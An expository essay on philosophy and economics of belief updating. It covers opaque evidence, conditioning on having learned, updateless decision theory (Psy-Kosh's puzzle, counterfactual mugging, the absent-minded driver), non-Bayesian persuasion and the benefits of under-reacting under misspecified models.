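An obvious objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is, so the example must misdescribe it. Ahmed and Salow reply that their description of the glance is natural too, and that they don't have to settle which view is right. They want to show that "look before you leap, if looking is free" is not a platitude, which follows if the principle depends on a disputed theory of perception. This modest conclusion doesn't establish that anyone actually loses money in this way.

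Another puzzle is how evidence could guide her bets if she doesn't know that she has it. Ahmed and Salow answer with the old example of Chrysippus's dog, which comes to three paths, finds no scent of its quarry on two of them, and sets off down the third. The dog acts rationally on a belief without knowing that it has one. They also offer a variant in which the agent does know what she prefers. Suppose she sees the clock for slightly longer when the hand is at an odd number, which lets her read it exactly, but she can't detect the extra time. After looking, she is either certain or 2/3 confident that the number is odd, so she always buys the bet on odd. She gains 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents the other half, an average loss of 10 cents.

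A glance at 52 might instead leave her with credences that peak in the middle, such as 0.8 for 52 and 0.1 for each neighbour. She would then be 0.8 confident in the right parity, and looking would help. Ahmed and Salow accept this but point out that if each neighbour gets more than 0.25, she is more than 0.5 confident in the wrong parity, and the problem returns at some price for the bets. They imagine that she guesses the position many times, is right one time in three and is never off by more than one, which would be evidence that her credences are this flat.

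However, her credences may centre on her guess instead of the true position, which would also explain that record. With the hand at 52, she would centre on 51, 52 and 53 equally often, and in two of those three cases she would correctly favour even. She is guaranteed to lose only if her credences centre exactly on the hand every time. Anyone who could inspect them could then read off the position, so she must be unable to do this herself. Those who think a rational agent always notices her own new credences will deny that this is possible. Gallow calls them internalists and their opponents externalists.

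Conditioning on "51, 52 or 53" keeps the three positions equally probable, so it could not produce the peaked credences. The agent needs Jeffrey's rule, as with the ball glimpsed in bad light. The rule weights her old conditional credences by her new credences in the positions. Suppose she thinks that a lamp in the next room is on with probability 0.9 when the hand is at an even number and 0.2 when it is at an odd one. Before the glance, her credence that the lamp is on is 0.55. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.76. With 1/3 on each position it would be only 0.43, so flat credences would mislead her about the lamp as well. Jeffrey's rule does not determine what her new credences in the positions should be.

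### Conditioning on having learned

In Monty Hall, the contestant did better by conditioning on how she got her information. *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (Schoenfield, 2017) proves a general result of this kind. If E is the strongest thing an agent learns, the rule with the highest expected accuracy is to condition on "I learned E" rather than on E itself. The proof extends Greaves and Wallace's theorem, which covers only evidence from a partition.

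1. An updating rule assigns a set of credences to each thing the agent might learn, and she adopts that set exactly when she learns that thing.
2. Only one thing can be the strongest thing she learns. So "I learned E₁", "I learned E₂" and so on form a partition, even if E₁ and E₂ overlap.
3. The credences assigned to E therefore affect her accuracy only in the possibilities where she learns E. Under a strictly proper score, the best credences for those possibilities are her prior credences conditional on "I learned E".

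When evidence is transparent, E and "I learned E" are true in the same possibilities, so conditioning on "I learned E" is the same as ordinary conditioning on E. Schoenfield argues that the two often differ. Someone who turns on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could also be raining there while the radio produces only static. If the weather has no effect on the radio, conditioning on the rain leaves her credence in static unchanged, whereas conditioning on having learned of the rain reduces it to zero. An internalist could say that what she really learns is a fact about her own experience, which she could not have missed. Schoenfield replies that people do miss such facts. For example, a listener may hear a reporter's British accent without noticing it.

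According to Zendejas Medina, Matthias Hild reached the same rule in 1998 through the Dutch strategy argument. When evidence may be opaque, an agent who plans to condition on E can face a sure loss, which she can avoid only by planning to condition on having learned E.

On the clock, the agent learns "51, 52 or 53" only at 52, so Schoenfield's rule makes her certain of 52. She always gets the parity right and wins 40 cents. But *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell, 2022) observes that the rule then amounts to "believe the truth", which someone who can see only to within one position can't follow. Externalists have a general reason to say that nobody can follow the rule when evidence is opaque, because it requires the agent to be certain what her evidence is, and they think she can't tell.

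Schoenfield considers a similar complaint by Aaron Bronfman, who would compare only rules that the agent can competently carry out. She replies that the theory is about ideal processing of information. It already requires agents to be certain of everything that follows logically from what they learn, and putting "I learned that" in front of a proposition before conditioning is one more operation on the same input. The comparison with logic seems weak, because "I learned that the hand is at 51, 52 or 53" does not follow from "the hand is at 51, 52 or 53". Schoenfield leaves open whether the rule is rational, but she claims that anyone who rejects it should give up the idea that the rational rule is the one with the highest expected accuracy.

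### Planning for mistakes

Isaacs and Russell think that the agent can't be sure of following ordinary conditioning either. If she might react at 52 as she would at 53, she can be sure of following a rule only if it gives the same credences at both positions. The same applies to 53 and 54, and so on round the dial. She can therefore be sure of following only rules that ignore the clock.

They suggest comparing rules by what happens when a fallible agent tries to follow them. In their model, the agent is equally likely to guess the true position or either of its neighbours, and she adopts the credences that the rule prescribes for the guessed position. They prove that the best plan is to condition on the three positions within one step of the guess. Her credences will often be centred on the wrong position, but they fit the facts because she makes these errors. The table applies their model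 to the 60-position clock and the 60-cent bets.

| What the agent does | Average Brier penalty for parity | Average result of betting |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 0.25 | 0 |
| Conditions on the three positions, without error | 0.44 | −60 cents |
| Conditions on having learned them, without error | 0 | +40 cents |
| Tries to condition on the three positions, but may misjudge the centre | 0.22 | +7 cents |
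| Tries to condition on having learned them, but may misjudge the centre | 0.67 | −27 cents |

Someone who can follow Schoenfield's rule perfectly should do so, but someone who tries to and guesses wrong two times in three would be better off not looking at the clock.

Gallow reaches a similar rule with a parable. An agent sees a number on a screen and tries to press the button with that number, but her hands shake and she sometimes hits the button next to it. She programs each button in advance to set her credences, which she cannot see. Suppose there are four numbers in a circle, all equally likely, and she hits the right button 80% of the time and each neighbour 10%. When she presses button 2, there is an 80% chance that the screen showed 2 and a 10% chance each for 1 and 3, so she should program button 2 to set those credences. Gallow's rule is a form of Jeffrey's rule in which the agent's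 error rates supply the input. It rules out any plan that would make her more confident in something whatever happens. If she is certain that she will make no mistakes, the rule becomes Schoenfield's.

Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, is surprised that conditioning comes out best on Isaacs and Russell's clock, because their proof looks more like an argument for Gallow's rule. Conditioning and Gallow's rule agree in this case because the three guesses are equally likely. With Gallow's error rates, the best plan would assign 80%, 10% and 10%, which differs from the result of conditioning on the three positions.

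Ordinary conditioning is not the best policy in another of Isaacs and Russell's examples. An agent is waiting in a café, and the next person to come in is equally likely to be an old friend or a stranger who looks similar. She always recognises her friend, but half the time she reacts to the stranger as she would to her friend. An externalist might say that she has conclusive evidence if her friend comes in and no relevant evidence if a stranger does, so she should plan to be certain in the first case and stay at 0.5 in the second. Her average Brier penalty under this plan is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 she would get by ignoring the person's face. The best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it is her friend if it is, and to be certain that it is a stranger if it is a stranger. This lowers the average penalty to 0.17, even though she will sometimes follow the plan for her friend when a stranger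 comes in.

Allowing for mistakes can also make the best plan depend on how accuracy is measured. Isaacs and Russell describe someone who can only have credence 0, 0.5 or 1 that her brother will get into music school. He has just won a competition, and 90% of applicants like him who win get in. By the Brier score she should move to 1, where her expected penalty is 0.1, compared with 0.25 at 0.5. By log loss she should stay at 0.5, because being certain of a falsehood has an infinite penalty. Schwarz objects that all three credences are wrong and that she ought to have the one her evidence supports. He thinks imperfect senses aren't a sign of irrationality, but being unable to match belief to evidence is. He seems right about her rationality, but his objection doesn't help her choose among the credences she can have.

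### Keeping ordinary conditioning

Zendejas Medina defends conditioning on E even when E is opaque. He argues that a rational agent has to carry out a plan when she has learned that its condition holds, not merely when it does hold. Suppose a poker player rightly plans to raise if she has the best hand. The next card gives her the best hand, but she can't see the other players' cards and has good reason to think she is behind. She doesn't have to raise, because she hasn't learned that she has the best hand. Similarly, the agent at the clock has learned that the clock's hand is at 51, 52 or 53, but has not learned that she learned it. She should therefore carry out her plan for the hand being at one of those positions, rather than her plan for having learned that it is. She finds the best credences for that plan by averaging accuracy over all three positions, which gives 1/3 for each.

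This explains why she can be rational without being certain of 52, but it doesn't stop her from losing money. If her credences always centre on the true position, she will still buy a losing bet, and she knows in advance that she will. The average over 51, 52 and 53 includes two positions at which she would have had different evidence and adopted different credences. It therefore measures how well one set of credences would do across all three positions, not how well she does by following the rule.

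In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) accepts both sides of this by arguing that conditioning is a bad plan but a good disposition. People naturally judge a plan by the results of carrying it out. The agent will carry out her plan for E only if she learns E, and she should take that into account, which leads to Schoenfield's rule. Horowitz thinks this standard goes too far as a test of rational belief. In one of her examples, a friend is choosing between a red and a spotted salamander and will match the choice to whatever you believe. Planning to be certain that it will be the red one would guarantee perfect accuracy, yet a credence of 0.5 seems more rational.

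By contrast, we can judge a disposition from outside, by whether the agent's new beliefs fit what she has learned and what she believed before. Conditioning does well by that standard because it uses everything she has learned and nothing more. Horowitz leaves the details open, and someone who already doubts conditioning could reasonably ask why fitting what she has learned matters more than being accurate.

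An agent deciding whether to look at the clock is choosing a plan. Ahmed and Salow recommend that she make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so for free, even if she doesn't learn the answer. If a computer can detect the hand's exact position, she should have it buy the bet on "even" when the hand is at an even number and the bet on "odd" otherwise. She then gains 40 cents without looking at the clock.

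## Deciding for a group after a coin toss, where the advance plan beats acting on the posterior

The agent at the unmarked clock lost money because she could not tell what her evidence was. An agent who knows exactly what her evidence is can also do badly by acting on it, if her choice matters in situations other than the one she is in.

### Ten people and a coin

A LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh posed a puzzle of this kind, and *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a post on the same forum, restates it in simpler terms. Ten people want to raise money for a charity. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. After heads he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider". After tails he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person only her own status, and each decider then says yes or no. The donation depends on the coin and the answers:

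| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say no | $700 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing.

Suppose the ten people can agree on a plan beforehand. If they all plan to say yes, they expect to raise 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550. Planning to say no raises $700 for certain, so they agree to say no.

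One of them then learns that she is a decider. Being chosen was nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so her credence in tails rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If she assumes that the other deciders will reason as she does, yes now seems worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, and she abandons the plan. Every other decider does the same, and they raise an average of $550 per round.

Her credence of 0.9 in tails is correct, because nine in ten of the rounds in which she is a decider follow tails. Her average Brier penalty in those rounds is 0.09, compared with 0.25 if she had stayed at 0.5. A commenter on the post explains how such a well-informed group can still do badly. In every round, nine of the ten people correctly infer from their own status how the coin landed and one infers it wrongly, but after heads the person who is wrong is the only decider.

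The $910 is a correct average for the rounds in which she is a decider. But if everyone answers as she does, her answer also affects the rounds in which she isn't a decider. The coin has probably landed heads in those rounds, so a group that says yes raises an average of only 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. The value of the plan is the average of the two figures, 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $190 = $550, but her calculation after updating leaves out the $190.

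Good's theorem does not apply here because it requires payoffs that depend only on the act and the state. When she is not a decider, the donation depends on what she would have said if she had been one. If she treats the other people's answers as fixed, the conflict disappears. If the others will all say yes, then yes is worth $910 to a decider and no is worth $70, and yes is also the better policy to choose in advance, by $550 to $130. If the others will all say no, then no is better both before and after she updates. She can therefore correctly conclude by conditioning that she should match the others, but conditioning doesn't determine which answer the ten people should settle on.

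### Paying after the coin has landed

The conflict is starker in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid after tails. She learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, she knows that paying will cost her $100 and gain her nothing, because the $10,000 comes only after heads. Nesov points out that if she had known about the game earlier, she could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing to pay. She would then have paid willingly after tails to avoid the fine.

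According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, implies that she should refuse to pay. Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed, implies that she should pay. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under her prior, then carries out the part that applies to her situation. She may use the evidence to work out which part applies, but she doesn't use it to reweigh the possibilities.

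### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can make the best advance plan differ from what seems best when the time comes to act, even without a predictor or other people. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

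He can't plan to leave only at the second exit, but he can decide at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². On average, the plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The best p is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 4/3, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always leaving.

Now he comes to an exit. With p at 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so his credence that this is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. From the second exit onward, a given p is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. He reconsiders p by calculating

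0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is 1.6 for his original plan and peaks at 1.8 when p = 1/3, so he wants to switch. But he will reason the same way at both exits, and continuing with probability 1/3 at each gives an average payoff of only 1. His credence would also be wrong. He would reach the second exit less often, so he should be 0.75 confident that he is at the first.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only plan that survives this kind of reconsideration is for the driver to continue with probability 4/9. That plan is worth about 1.19, still less than 4/3. They trace the problem to standard decision theory's assumption that the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. The driver's case violates this assumption because whether he is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first.

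In a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai (2009) recommends that the driver remember or recompute the plan at each exit and carry it out. A commenter there identifies a further mistake in the driver's reasoning. Even if he lets his credence change with p, his average payoff is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. This average counts a trip twice if it reaches both exits, because the driver does the calculation at each one, but each trip pays off only once. Psy-Kosh's deciders make a similar mistake when nine of them each count the same $1,000.

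### A buyer who is hard to convince

Like Omega, salespeople respond to what the agent would do. In models of persuasion, a sender decides what information to provide, and a receiver updates on it and acts. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, analyse receivers who depart from Bayes' rule in ways the sender knows about. Their 2020 working paper describes a firm that wants to sell a product to a customer who doesn't know how well it will suit her.

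Suppose a product is worth between $0 and $100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and its price is $60. Without more information, she expects it to be worth $50, so she doesn't buy. The firm can design a trial that shows whether the value is above some cutoff. It wants to sell as often as possible, so it chooses the lowest cutoff that will still persuade her.

If she updates by Bayes' rule, the firm sets the cutoff at $20. A good result then means the value is between $20 and $100, or $60 on average, and she is just willing to buy. She buys 80% of the time, but some of those purchases are worth only $20 or $30 to her, and her average gain is zero. Suppose instead that she uses the averaging rule, with weight γ on the Bayesian posterior, and the firm knows it. With γ = 0.5, a cutoff of $20 would raise her estimate only to $55. The firm has to raise the cutoff to $40, which makes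 the Bayesian estimate $70 and hers $60.

| γ | Cutoff the firm chooses | How often she buys | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conditioning) | $20 | 80% | $0 |
| 1/2 | $40 | 60% | $6 |
| 1/3 | $60 | 40% | $8 |
| 1/4 | $80 | 20% | $6 |
| Below 1/5 | None works | Never | $0 |

At γ = 1/3 the customer buys exactly when the product is worth more than it costs, as she would with perfect information. De Clippel and Zhang measure the gain by actual outcomes, whatever she believes about them.

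The benefit comes entirely from the firm's response. If the trial had a fixed cutoff of $30, a Bayesian customer would buy after a good result and gain $3.50 on average, while one with γ = 0.5 would estimate the value at $57.50 and gain nothing. As Bervoets and colleagues point out, such results depend on strategic interaction.

Sluggish updating can also bring out more information when there is no bad purchase to prevent. In another example in the working paper, a manager thinks a new venture is equally likely to be good or bad. She will assign it to Abe if she is moderately confident that it is good, but to his colleague Bob if her credence goes above 0.8. Abe designs the test and wants the job, so he makes sure that good news raises her credence no higher than 0.8. If she moves only nine-tenths of the way to the Bayesian posterior, he can design a test in which good news justifies a credence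 of 5/6, because her credence will still rise only to 0.8. The test is then more informative, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023), in *Cheap talk with prior-biased inferences*, find a related benefit when the sender already has the information and can say anything without penalty. A receiver who gives too much weight to her prior reacts less to each message, but this doesn't make the messages less truthful. The total welfare of the sender and receiver can exceed the upper bound for a receiver without this bias.

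A sender who can give information more than once can take back some of these gains. De Clippel and Zhang allow only one experiment, but *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) drops that assumption. Suppose the firm sets the cutoff at $22, so that a good result means an average value of $61, and repeatedly shows the result to the customer with γ = 0.5. If she treats it as new each time, her estimate rises from $50 to $55.50, $58.25, $59.63 and then $60.31, and she buys. Her average gain falls from $6 to 78 cents. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that in many standard settings a sender benefits from giving such a receiver information in steps, but never from doing so with a Bayesian one.

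### Keeping the credences and changing the choice

A defender of conditioning can reply that it is a rule for belief, and that the agents in these cases go wrong only when they turn beliefs into choices. DiGiovanni (2024, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*) similarly argues that an updating rule needs its own justification, and that a poor fit with some decision theory is no evidence against it.

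A comment on *SUDT: a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*, a post about similar cases, suggests that an agent who decides jointly with others should count herself as only partly responsible for the decision. This works well for Psy-Kosh's puzzle. After tails, each decider would count one-ninth of the donation. Her credence in tails is still 0.9, so saying yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and saying no is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. She says no, as planned. Armstrong (2011) instead uses anthropic decision theory, which relies on agents' beliefs about how their decisions are linked. He makes only the practical claim that agents who follow it can secure certain gains.

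The driver can also keep his credence of 0.6 if he changes only his present choice and assumes he will follow the plan at the other exit. Leaving is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a best plan always passes this test. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) likewise conclude in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox.

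However, a plan can pass the test without being the best one. Dai notes that several plans can pass in problems of this kind, and both "everyone says yes" and "everyone says no" pass in Psy-Kosh's puzzle. The fix also depends on which credence is right. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another reasonable way of assigning credences, which divides the probability of each whole trip equally among the exits on it. The driver would then be 2/3 confident that he is at the first exit and would strictly prefer to continue. They point out that in a similar problem, someone who assigned credences this way would accept a series of bets that loses money on average.

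The reply succeeds for the buyer if she can make a binding promise. Suppose she conditions, but the firm knows she will refuse to buy unless her estimate is at least $80. The firm will then set the cutoff at $60, and she will gain $8 on average with accurate credences throughout. She needs a reputation for being hard to persuade, and sluggish updating is one way to get it. But she must be prepared to turn down a product she believes is worth $70, so she too has to follow a plan that she would reject if she acted on her posterior.

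In counterfactual mugging, the reply defends only the agent's credence. She is right to be certain of tails, but no way of sharing out responsibility can make paying worthwhile, because paying leaves her $100 poorer in every possibility still open to her. She can pay only by giving weight to an outcome she knows did not occur. A defender of conditioning must either accept that she should sometimes choose this way or say that she should refuse. Either way, conditioning and then maximising expected utility is not the policy she would have chosen before the toss.

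### Whether to keep to the plan

Piccione and Rubinstein have no settled solution to the driver's paradox, but they think it obvious that he ought to commit himself to the best plan. The simplest case for updateless agents is that they get the benefits of such commitments without needing contracts or fines. Nor does the benefit have to be a matter of averages. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. (Some agents who update would pay here too, if they took their own choice as a sign of what they would have done after the other result.)

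DiGiovanni objects to judging an agent from a point of view she never had. If she first hears of Omega after the coin has landed tails, she never had the chance to choose a policy for the toss, so she breaks no plan by refusing to pay. DiGiovanni accepts that she may have good reason to become updateless from now on, using the prior she has when she makes the change. She would then pay in future games but not in the present one.

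Commenters on Nesov's post raise a related problem about which prior the agent should use. They imagine No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent is about to meet one of the two and doesn't know which, a policy of paying is better only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. Once Omega appears, she knows that it isn't No-mega. One commenter asks why she may use that knowledge but not the knowledge that the coin landed tails. An updateless agent has to fix a point after which she stops updating on what she learns, and her decision can depend on which point she picks.

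The prior may also leave out something important. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post motivated by the worry that advanced AI systems might commit too early, explores this with a game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy and moves first. Suppose she gets 4 if he swerves and she doesn't, 1 if she swerves and he doesn't, and −5 if they crash. If her policy is never to swerve, he will foresee this and swerve. A driver known to be updateless therefore has an advantage over one who would reconsider. This gives both drivers a reason to commit before they have thought carefully.

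Alice adopts this policy, and the other driver keeps coming. It only now occurs to her that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If she ignores the thought and keeps to her plan, she crashes. The post recommends that she work out what prior she should have had at the start, given the possibilities she is now aware of, and follow the best policy under that prior. If that prior gives crazy drivers a probability of 0.5, never swerving has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5, and swerving when the other driver doesn't has an expected value of 1, so she swerves. If it gives them a probability of only 0.1, never swerving has an expected value of 3.1, so she keeps going, even though she can infer that she is about to crash because a sane driver would have predicted her choice and swerved.

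A sane driver can also exploit Alice's openness to new ideas. If the driver foresees that refusing to swerve will make her think of crazy drivers and give them a probability of 0.5, the driver can refuse for that reason, and Alice then gets 1 instead of 4. The post reports that no rule can always follow the best policy by the revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation, and it favours following the best policy. That still requires a way to choose the revised prior. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between Alice's credences in the possibilities she already knew about, but it does not directly constrain her credence in crazy drivers, which determines whether she swerves.

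## A coin that no hypothesis describes, where slower updating predicts better

Alice left crazy drivers out of her prior until she thought of them. Other agents never think of the possibility they left out, and conditioning cannot add it, because conditioning only moves credence among the hypotheses they started with. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if it does not include the process that produces the data. The fifth condition, that the prior fits the environment, then fails, and more evidence may not fix the problem. Bervoets and colleagues show that a rule that under-reacts to evidence can predict better than conditioning in this situation.

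In one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, 3/4 and 1/4. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Every head triples her odds on 3/4 and every tail divides them by 3, so after 20 heads and 10 tails they are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. She is soon practically certain of 3/4, and further tosses tend to make her more certain.

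The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false ends up certain of the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth (or of a group of them, if several tie). Each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses by the difference in their log losses, and by the law of large numbers the average of these changes approaches the difference in KL divergence. Here the divergence is 0.017 for 3/4 and 0.384 for 1/4, so the log odds on 3/4 grow by an average of 0.366 per toss.

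The error adds an average of 0.017 nats to her log loss per toss (a nat is the unit of log loss when natural logarithms are used). It can also cost her money. If a ticket that pays $1 on heads is on sale for 70 cents, she buys it expecting to gain 5 cents, but loses 3.3 cents on average. If she had given credence 5/6 to a 3/4 chance of heads and 1/6 to a 1/4 chance, she would have predicted heads with the correct probability, 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3, and would not have bought the ticket.

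### Moving part of the way

The averaging rule from the urn example, which moves only a fraction γ of the way to the Bayesian posterior, can reach those weights. Suppose the agent is nearly certain of 3/4 and has a tiny credence left in 1/4. Under Bayes' rule, a head divides that credence by about 3 and a tail multiplies it by about 3. Heads are twice as common as tails, so three typical tosses (two heads and a tail) multiply it by about 1/3 × 1/3 × 3 = 1/3, and it shrinks toward zero. If she moves only a tenth of the way each time, a head multiplies it by about 14/15 and a tail by about 6/5, so three typical tosses multiply it by about 1.05 and it grows.

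Her credence in the other hypothesis stops growing, on average, when it reaches 1/6. Her credence in 3/4 is then 5/6, so a head would raise the Bayesian posterior for 3/4 by 0.104 and a tail would lower it by 0.208. Heads are twice as common as tails, so the two effects cancel on average.

With a constant fraction, her credence never settles and keeps fluctuating around this point. The fraction must also be small enough. For this coin, any constant γ above about 0.35 lets the credence in 1/4 die out, and she ends up at 3/4 like a Bayesian. Bervoets and colleagues therefore concentrate on fractions that shrink as the data accumulate, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They require the fractions to add up to infinity, so that she can still move any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the noise eventually becomes negligible. Each step then has the form

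change in credence = γ × (average Bayesian posterior − current credence) + γ × noise

where the average uses the true chances of the next observation. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced algorithms of this form in 1951, as a way to find where an average equals zero from noisy measurements. In this case, the average movement always improves the expected log score of the agent's predictions. The hard part of the proof is ruling out convergence to the wrong resting points. Certainty in any single hypothesis is one of these, because someone who is certain never moves.

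According to the theorem, her predictions converge, with probability 1, to those of whichever mixture of her hypotheses has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If some mixture matches the truth, her predictions converge to the true probabilities. But if the coin's chance of heads were 0.9, the best mixture of 3/4 and 1/4 would be 3/4 alone, and she would do no better in the long run than a Bayesian.

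Under-reaction alone does not keep the agent from becoming certain of 3/4. Tempering also makes each toss count for less, but the agent still becomes certain because tempering shrinks the effects of heads and tails on the log odds in the same proportion.

### A gauge read backwards

Predicting the data well is different from having accurate credences about what produces them. Bervoets and colleagues give an example with two states and two signals, which we can picture as a boiler with a gauge. The gauge shows green two-thirds of the time if the boiler is safe and one-third of the time if it isn't. The agent thinks it shows green 10% of the time if the boiler is safe and 90% if it isn't, so she has the colours the wrong way round and overestimates how reliable the gauge is.

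Suppose the boiler is safe. A Bayesian sees mostly green and becomes certain it is unsafe. With shrinking fractions, the agent's credence that it is safe converges to 7/24, because 7/24 × 0.1 + 17/24 × 0.9 = 2/3, the true frequency of green. Her Brier penalty is 0.50, compared with 1 for the Bayesian. But she would have done better to ignore the gauge, since a credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25.

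If she has the colours the right way round but still overrates the gauge, a Bayesian correctly becomes certain that the boiler is safe. The slow rule stops at a probability of 17/24, with a penalty of 0.085. In both cases, the slow rule's predictions of the gauge are perfect and the Bayesian's are wrong. By the Brier score for the boiler, slow updating is better only if the chance that she has the colours reversed is above about 15%.

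### When one of the hypotheses is true

In *Non-Bayesian Learning* (2010), Epstein, Noor and Sandroni studied the averaging rule when the agent's hypotheses include the truth. They proved that an agent who under-reacts still forecasts accurately eventually, as long as she doesn't stop learning and decides how far to move towards the Bayesian posterior before she sees each observation. On average, the Bayesian posterior in the true hypothesis is at least as high as her current credence in it, so even moving part of the way tends to help. An agent who over-reacts may become certain of a false hypothesis, because large swings can drive her credence in the truth to zero.

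The timing of the choice matters. Suppose the true chance of heads is 3/4, and an agent moves all the way to the Bayesian posterior after a tail but only a tenth of the way after a head. Once her credence in 3/4 is small, a head multiplies it by about 1.2 and a tail divides it by 3. Four typical tosses, three heads and a tail, multiply it by 1.2³/3 = 0.58, so she ends up certain of 1/4 even though she never moves past the Bayesian posterior.

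Confirmation bias can do similar damage with the original coin. Bervoets and colleagues describe an agent who shifts her credence three times as far when a toss agrees with the hypothesis she currently favours. She may settle at a credence of 0.3 in the 3/4 hypothesis and so predict heads with probability 0.4. She then loses 0.145 nats per toss, about eight times the Bayesian's loss. Their argument for under-reaction therefore supports reacting more weakly to all the evidence, whichever hypothesis it favours.

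### Slow traders in a market

To test the common economic argument that markets drive out irrational traders, Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, compared a Bayesian with a trader who always moves the same fraction of the way to the Bayesian posterior. Both have the same hypotheses, information and patience. Massari proved that the slow trader never loses all his wealth to the Bayesian, whatever the sequence of events. The Bayesian loses everything to the slow trader if some mixture of the hypotheses predicts better than any single one and the under-reaction is strong enough.

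If the slow trader starts with equal credence in two hypotheses and moves a tenth of the way to the Bayesian posterior each time, his total log loss will exceed that of the better hypothesis by at most 6.9 nats, however long trading continues. The Bayesian's limit is only 0.7 nats, but she can fall behind a mixture of the hypotheses without limit. If she and someone who always predicts 2/3 both have logarithmic utility and bet on the coin, her wealth relative to the other bettor's halves about every 40 tosses.

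This trader avoids the Dutch strategy that is supposed to exploit slow updaters, because Massari assumes that he foresees his own updating. Suppose he moves halfway to the Bayesian posterior each time. He gives the first toss a 0.5 chance of heads and knows that after a head he will give the next one 0.5625. He therefore values a ticket that pays $1 on two heads at 0.5 × 0.5625, or 28 cents. If he priced it by averaging over his hypotheses instead, he would pay up to 31 cents, and a bettor could exploit the difference. With foresight, his prices for sequences of tosses come from a single probability distribution, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Only bets on the hypotheses themselves would expose him, and no finite number of tosses can settle those.

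Survival is a low standard, though. In *Strategically biased learning in market interactions* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2022), two traders choose in advance how much to under-react. In equilibrium, one is Bayesian and the other moves only a tenth of the way to the Bayesian posterior. Each expects, by their own beliefs, to gain from trading with someone who disagrees, but in the actual results, strong under-reaction could lead to a long early period of poor predictions and low welfare. *Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani) compares four ways of learning in two misspecified settings and finds them difficult to rank in general.

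### Comparing biases by the decisions they affect

The hypothesis with the lowest log loss isn't always the one that earns the most money. According to *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (Massari and Newton, 2020), Bayes' rule might not settle on the hypothesis that leads to the best-paying actions. The rain forecasters from the first section show how this can happen. If it rains one day in ten and an agent considers only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.001, she will become certain of 0.3, which has the lower log loss. She will then pay 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and lose 10 cents on average. If she had believed 0.001, she would have turned the ticket down.

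In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) count one bias as more harmful than another only if it leads to a lower actual expected payoff in every decision problem, so they don't have to choose a single measure. Their framework covers misspecified Bayesians and people who temper the evidence, but not the averaging rule.

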